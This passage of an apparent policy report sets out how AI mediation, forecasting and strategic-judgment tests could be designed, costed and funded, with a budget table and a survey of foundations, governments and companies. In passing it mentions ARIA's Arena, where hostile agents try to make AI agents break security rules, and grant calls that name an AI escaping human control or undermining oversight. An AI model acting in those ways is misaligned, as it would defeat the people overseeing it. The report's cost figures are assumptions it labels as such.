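- **Human baseline:** the same number of professionals for each task, with similar experience, working in their own speciality.
- **Elicitation:** the same staff time and computing budget for each task.
- **Frequency:** tests of both tasks on the same days, using the same models, including older ones to backdate the crossings.

Even with equal effort, tests may reveal a larger share of a model's ability in one area than in another, because extra computing helps more when a model can check its own work. Testers could check for this by running every task with the normal amount of computing and again with ten times as much. If the mediation score rose sharply and the cyber score hardly moved, the normal amount was too small for mediation, and the first comparison understated the model's mediation ability.

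The result for each pair would be the number of months between the two crossing dates. With the invented scatter of six months for each test, this gap would vary between pairs with a standard deviation of about 8.5 months. The average of ten pairs would then be accurate to within about six months, with 95% confidence, and the average of forty pairs to within three. Ten pairs would be enough to confirm or rule out a lead of two years, but they could easily miss a lead of four months.

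The choice of task pairs could decide the result, so people who disagree about the answer should choose the pairs together before testing begins. FRI already uses this kind of collaboration. Some tasks would still have no good match, particularly crisis decisions that nobody can grade.

The same data could then show how much unequal testing distorts the measured lead. The researchers would recalculate the lead after discarding most of the coordination results, keeping only those from one test a year, on two tasks, with the smaller computing budget. If hazards were four months ahead in the full data and 16 months ahead in the reduced data, unequal testing would have added a year to their apparent lead.

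The second part would be an experiment with several hundred officials. A random half would read a summary of today's public record, and the other half would read the results of the matched tests. The researchers would then ask everyone when AI passed, or will pass, professionals at each skill, and how they would divide a fixed budget between preparing for hazards and adopting useful tools. With 200 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a little over a quarter of a standard deviation.

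Suppose one group of officials reads today's record and another reads the results of matched tests, which put hazards four months ahead. If the first group believes the lead is 18 months and spends less on useful tools than the second, the record has misled them in a way that matters. If they guess about four months, they have allowed for the imbalance on their own. They might also get the lead badly wrong but divide the budget as the second group does, because they based their decision on how much harm each skill could do rather than on which came first.

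## Who could pay for the missing tests

A demanding mediation test with real people would cost roughly $5 million over three years, which several foundations and governments could afford. Price alone does not explain why nobody runs one. Most funders in this field pay for research on AI risks, for new tools, or for projects that end within two years, and a recurring mediation test fits none of these well.

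### What a regular test would cost

Past grants give some idea of what each part would cost. Open Philanthropy's *FutureSearch benchmark for language model forecasting* records a grant of $606,600 to build a free public test of how well models forecast geopolitical events. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute forecasting benchmark* records a grant of $100,000 for work with a university laboratory. New questions are a separate expense, and Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch — Forecasting Question Automation* lists $356,000 in May 2025 for research on generating them automatically. Human experts can cost more than the benchmark itself. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI progress forecasting panel* records $1,071,000 for two years of forecasts from a panel of AI experts, or about $535,000 a year.

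The closest published price for a regular test that involves negotiation comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) sought a partner to build and run an "Arena" in which AI agents carry out tasks with one another while hostile agents try to make them break their security rules. ARIA set aside about £10 million for three years. It also tentatively planned £250,000 in prizes each quarter and a £1 million grand prize each season, apparently on top of the contract. If a season lasts a year, the prizes total £2 million a year.

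The budget below is for a test of mediation between people. Suppose a tester runs two rounds a year, each with 40 new disputes. Pairs of paid volunteers play the two sides, and five pairs play each dispute under each of six conditions. Four conditions each use a different leading model as the mediator, one uses a professional mediator, and one has no mediator. That makes 200 sessions per condition in each round, and each session takes an hour and a half, including the briefing. The hourly rates and salaries are assumptions.

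| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Four people at $200,000 each, including overheads | $800,000 |
| People playing the two sides | 7,200 hours at $30 | $216,000 |
| Writing and reviewing disputes | 80 disputes, ten expert hours each at $200 | $160,000 |
| Professional mediators | 600 hours at $200 | $120,000 |
| Checking fairness and honesty | A quarter of the sessions, half an expert hour each at $200 | $60,000 |
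| Model access and elicitation | Publicly available models, including practice runs | $50,000 |
| Total | | About $1.4 million |

Building the software and trying out the first disputes would cost extra. If that cost about $600,000, as the geopolitical forecasting benchmark did, the total for three years of testing would be $4.8 million. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, this is a little over a third of the cost of ARIA's Arena.

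The test needs 1,700 hours of experts' time a year, so paying them $500 an hour would raise the annual cost to about $1.9 million. More precise results would also cost more. If two mediators each settle about half of their disputes, 200 sessions apiece would measure the difference between their settlement rates to within about ten percentage points at best. Halving that margin takes four times as many sessions, which would add about $1 million a year for volunteers and mediators.

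A cheaper version with simulated parties would cost about $660,000 a year, assuming two staff, the same number of new disputes, and three professional mediators who each handle every dispute. But it would have the weaknesses of existing simulations. Even the full version can't show whether agreements last, because its volunteers leave when the test ends.

Testing the other two skills would probably cost less. Forecasting already has working tests, so a new sponsor would mainly pay for fresh human baselines. The expert panel's cost of $535,000 a year roughly indicates how much those would be. A test of strategic judgment could reuse the methods FutureSearch and CSIS developed, although someone would have to keep writing new questions.

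### What foundations have offered

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) came closest to paying for this kind of work on purpose. Its *Request for Proposals* invited projects on AI for forecasting and for sound reasoning. The foundation planned to spend $8–10 million, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million lasting six months to two years. It preferred nonprofits, and applicants proposing a new test of forecasting accuracy would have needed to make a strong case that it improved on ForecastBench, Bench to the Future and Metaculus's benchmark.

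The foundation was also interested in tests of how relevant AI forecasting tools are to important decisions. Few such tests exist yet. It favored evaluators who would publish their results and add new models as they came out, because it hoped this would make developers compete to improve. Tests like these could have closed part of the gap in forecasting.

Mediation was a much smaller part of the call. The nearest example was tools called "arbitrators", which help the two sides of an argument communicate. One version would read a debate and suggest bets the participants could make with each other. Coefficient Giving also set the scope to avoid encouraging abilities with "agentic or deceptive potential". This sensible precaution would probably have ruled out a negotiation test that rewarded bluffing, and it might have made a test of strategic judgment hard to justify. In any case, two years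 of the mediation test described above would have cost $3.4 million including set-up, more than three times the largest typical grant.

The call closed on 7 February 2026. On 25 February Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It said it would still assess the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, and Coefficient Giving now makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Neither notice gives a reason for the closure or lists the proposals that were funded.

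Forecasting had been a separate programme for only about two years. The foundation announced it in February 2024 in *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program*. Commenters there were already questioning what earlier grants to forecasting platforms had achieved for the money. Longterm Wiki lists ForecastBench as funded until mid-2027. After that, its organisers may have to seek support from a fund focused mainly on the risk from advanced AI.

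Some critics think even that would be too generous. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction platform Manifold estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good per dollar, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The forecaster argues that this spending has not demonstrably led to better decisions, and that if forecasts were useful, most of the money would pay people to answer important questions, but it has gone to platforms and software.

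Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that ForecastBench's projections had interested senior decision-makers in US national security. He wrote that the institute had advised some of them and had contacts at CAISI and the British science department. He could not share most of the details, so outsiders cannot judge how much difference the work made. He declared his obvious interest in the outcome and admitted to real uncertainty about whether forecasting research will have enough effect.

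The criticism is stronger against paying for more forecasts than against testing AI forecasters, which officials may consult anyway. Rosenberg suggested making "AI measurement" its own funding area, alongside AI governance and technical safety research. Tests of mediation and strategic judgment would fit there more easily than in a forecasting programme. But a sponsor would still want to know which decision a new test would change, and the critic is right that supporters of forecasting have often been vague about this.

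The foundation has offered larger sums for testing hazards. In a call for better capability evaluations, open until April 2025, Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million. New benchmarks had to measure capabilities relevant to a global catastrophe. The examples included cyber attack, automated AI research, and abilities that could undermine human oversight, such as persuasion. For the same two years, a hazard tester could therefore ask for five times the typical maximum in the forecasting call.

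Strategic judgment could have qualified under these rules. The call listed the ability to develop winning strategies in complex, competitive settings, because an AI system that had escaped human control could use it. Applicants could also propose other capabilities if they could explain specifically how each might contribute to a catastrophe. In a separate part of the call, on the science of evaluation, they could propose work on harmless capabilities as long as the methods could transfer to dangerous ones. A researcher might have used that funding to study how to score mediation, but could hardly have used it to run a regular mediation test.

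In an earlier call, in November 2023, the foundation invited benchmarks of AI agents on consequential real-world tasks, not only those involving catastrophic risks. It funded the two forecasting benchmarks above through that call. British and American government testers later examined models before release using other tests it had funded, including Cybench for cyber skills and LAB-Bench for biology. This is evidence that a foundation can pay to build a test that a government then adopts. However, governments were already looking for hazards when they adopted those tests, and no official tester is looking for a mediation benchmark.

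### Smaller programmes and new donors

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a natural sponsor, given its interest in measuring cooperation. Its *Guidelines for Benchmarks and Evaluations* announced plans to organise a suite of benchmarks with other researchers "later in 2025". A copy from July 2026 had the same wording and did not mention a launch. A delay would matter more than usual because the foundation said it was unlikely to fund proposals that overlapped heavily with the suite. A researcher with an idea for a similar test would have had to join the project or look for money elsewhere.

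Its technical conditions would suit a mediation test. Applicants have to explain why AI progress will not soon make their test too easy, and the foundation suggests a difficulty scale that can rise as models improve. They also have to describe the other participants in detail, which would show whether a mediator had been tested with only one kind of simulated party. But the foundation is most interested in how AI agents cooperate with each other, and an agent that does this well may still misjudge two angry neighbours.

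In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* supported people at an earlier stage, offering stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks of work on tools that help people understand complex situations and coordinate. Fellows would write plans, build prototypes and present them to possible funders, and the foundation was open to supporting some of them afterwards. A fellow could have built a first version of a mediation test in that time, although the largest stipend would pay for only 250 hours of professional mediators' time at the assumed rate.

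Schmidt Sciences, another large philanthropic funder, is more interested in the quality of evaluations than in any of the three skills. Its 2026 agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, calls for research on how a test can predict behaviour in real use and stay informative when developers train models to pass it. A mediation test would need to do both. The agenda also lists "strategic competence" among the properties researchers should learn to measure when AI systems interact, but it does so under the heading of multi-agent risk, so the skill gets attention because it could be dangerous, as it does in the European code.

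Much more money may soon be available. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that a further $40 billion a year depends on two stock market listings. Stan also mentions a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated misbehaving OpenAI agents. That grant would pay for the three-year mediation test seven times over. *Closing the LTFF*, a fund manager's account of the end of the Long-Term Future Fund, describes other grantmakers working out how to spend billions from employees of AI companies.

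These donors would have a conflict of interest if their wealth were still in AI shares, because a poor score for their company's model could cost them money. They could reduce the conflict by selling the shares first, or by paying the whole grant upfront to a tester they could not remove. A harder problem is that most of this money seems likely to go to AI safety, as their predecessors' did. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving invited founders to start ambitious safety organisations, and its *Project Tailwind* describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". That description fits mediation testing well, but an applicant would have to argue that better mediation makes advanced AI safer, for instance by helping rival states agree on limits.

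### What governments could pay for

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which research teams forecast world events. The agency chose the questions and scored the answers, while the teams developed the methods. A team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers did best, and its most accurate forecasters became the first superforecasters, the human standard that AI forecasters now try to beat. IARPA could run a similar contest between AI systems and its own analysts. But research agencies usually stop funding a project once it has proved that something is possible, and a yearly test needs a sponsor that will keep funding it after that.

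DARPA, the US military's research agency, has supported work closer to mediation. Its SHADE programme funded research on AI for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. The programme's full name includes the words "arbitration and diplomatic engagement", so military research budgets can evidently cover such subjects. The game's fixed rules and clear winner make it convenient for comparing strategies, but its players compete for territory, unlike a mediator at a real peace conference.

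ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the best-funded public coordination programme described here, has nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate, negotiate and check each other's claims on people's behalf. Its Arena will open in early 2027, some months later than planned. According to ARIA, agents there will run organisations in a small economy, trading and selling real products, while other teams earn rewards for exposing the agents' weaknesses. The Arena should show a good deal about how well agents bargain, but it will not measure how well an AI helps two people settle a quarrel.

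The Arena's scoring would be worth copying. ARIA proposes to score each agent separately on usefulness and security, because an agent could avoid leaking anything by never talking to anyone, but then it would achieve nothing. A mediation test could similarly score settlements and fairness separately. A mediator that never proposed anything would avoid unfair deals, and one that bullied the weaker party might settle nearly every case, but neither would do well on both scores.

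Outsiders can also suggest new challenges for the Arena, and ARIA can add or retire challenges every quarter. A researcher could therefore propose one that tests AI mediation between agents at little cost. For larger projects, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £100,000 to £3 million per team for work lasting 3 to 18 months, and ARIA's priorities for tools include negotiation. An award of £3 million would cover the first 18 months of the mediation test, with its set-up, if ARIA accepted a test involving people. The Arena's initial contract runs for only 12 months, though ARIA can renew it up to a total of three years.

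AISI and CAISI have the best access to models. AISI has also invited outsiders to build tests, but it limited one such call, now closed, to "extreme risks". Either institute could start cheaply with ForecastBench's questions, but a mediation test would need staff and money that could otherwise go to hazard tests.

Ministries and international organisations would make better sponsors for mediation tests because they would use the results. The United Nations keeps a standby team of mediation advisers who support peace talks at short notice. If the UN or a foreign ministry lent experts for the 1,700 hours in the budget above, the annual cost would fall by about a quarter, and the human baseline would come from practising mediators. But a foreign ministry with a stake in the disputes would have to open the test to other countries.

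A justice ministry has the strongest practical reason to pay. Its courts have plenty of small disputes to test on, and they often learn when an agreement breaks down because the parties come back. If a court system had 100,000 suitable disputes a year, the $1.4 million test would cost $14 per dispute. That may be less than the court would save in staff time if a reliable AI mediator settled some of them early. But the wish to save time could distort the test, since a court with a long waiting list may care more about clearing cases than about whether the weaker party got a fair deal. A good arrangement would have someone outside the court score fairness.

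### What companies could pay for

AI developers might pay for a mediation test because they could train on it. BlueDot Impact expects a developer that likes a sample to buy about 100 problems, check their quality and then order more. These orders could pay for a large stock of disputes without a grant. But the seller would depend on repeat orders from the companies whose models it was scoring. It could avoid this conflict of interest by selling only practice disputes, while an independent sponsor paid for the private test set and published the scores.

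Announcing its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy wrote that as the stakes rise, "we can't trust AI companies to verify their own claims". It was writing about dangerous capabilities, where a company may want a low score. The concern also applies to mediation, because a company would want a high score and would be tempted to choose easy disputes.

Developers can also pay into a common fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with several foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn, and it raised more than $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared over $5 million, an average of roughly $450,000 each. Most concern biological or cyber risks, or the behaviour of AI agents. A University of Toronto project studies how punishment regulates groups of AI agents, which is related to cooperation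 but does not test mediation between people.

The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, first managed the fund and acted as an intermediary between the developers and the researchers. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are the same four companies, took over. The Forum intends to spend the remaining money on narrow projects on urgent obstacles to AI safety and security. So the fund is now less independent and even less likely to support a broad mediation test.

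Forecasting companies that pay for tests risk designing tests of their own products. FutureSearch, for instance, received the $606,600 grant for a public benchmark while also building AI research agents. Public questions and an outside scorer can largely control this conflict of interest, because anyone can check whether an event happened. These controls would work less well in mediation, because judging whether a settlement is fair takes an expert, and the company could choose the expert.

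Forecasting platforms are in a better position than most sponsors because their users already produce questions and human predictions. Metaculus continuously ranks major AI models on most of its open questions and compares them with its professional forecasters and wider community. Adding a new model therefore costs relatively little. But platforms need to pay for staff and expert forecasters, and the critic of forecasting grants reports that Metaculus receives millions of dollars a year from donors.

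Betting markets have far more money. The same critic puts their annual trading at about $500 billion, but much of that is bets on basketball players' statistics and the next few minutes of Bitcoin's price. A market that sponsored a test of AI forecasters would also have a stake in the result, since accurate AI systems could trade on its platform or make its prices less valuable.

### Which skills have a plausible sponsor

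The table compares the main potential funders. The last column lists the coordination skills each could plausibly pay to test, judging by its past grants and current aims.

| Funder | Independence | Staying power | Access to models | Skills it might cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Does not build AI; future donors may own AI shares | Grants of up to two years; its forecasting programme has closed | Mostly public models | Forecasting; strategic judgment as a risk |
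| Cooperative AI Foundation | A research charity | Unclear; its guidelines still describe the 2025 suite as planned | Mostly public models | Cooperation between AI agents |
| ARIA | Government body | One-year contract for the Arena, renewable up to three years | Agents that teams enter | Negotiation between AI agents |
| AISI and CAISI | Government bodies that need developers' cooperation | Regular testing since 2023–24 | Best, including unreleased models | Forecasting; perhaps strategic judgment |
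| Foreign and justice ministries | No AI products to sell, but a possible stake in the disputes | Good if they use the tools every year | Products they might buy | Mediation; forecasting for their own analysts |
| AI Safety Fund | Developers provide part of the money and their forum manages it | Limited money left | Potentially good | None directly |
| Forecasting companies and platforms | They sell forecasts or depend on donors | As long as their customers or donors stay | Mostly public models and their own systems | Forecasting |

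Forecasting tests have the best funding prospects. If Coefficient Giving stopped paying for ForecastBench, companies would still want to prove their systems' accuracy, and Metaculus would still have questions and human forecasts to compare them with. The expensive human baseline is most likely to lose funding. Companies have less reason to pay for it once they can advertise that their systems have caught up with human forecasters. A government that relied on the systems' forecasts would have more reason to pay.

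Tests of strategic judgment will probably get funding for other purposes. Foundations may fund them because strategic judgment could help an AI escape control, and defence ministries may run them as part of their planning. Both could produce good measurements, but the foundations would mostly study whether a model can outwit people, and the ministries would keep many of their results secret. A diplomat might therefore still have no public evidence about which model gives sound advice in a crisis.

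Mediation between people is the one skill that still has no sponsor. A justice ministry could reasonably fund tests on small claims and neighbour disputes, where it has enough cases to learn from and savings to pay for the test. Ceasefires and treaties offer neither the cases nor the savings, and the governments that would gain most from a trustworthy mediator would each prefer that someone else pay to prove it was fair.
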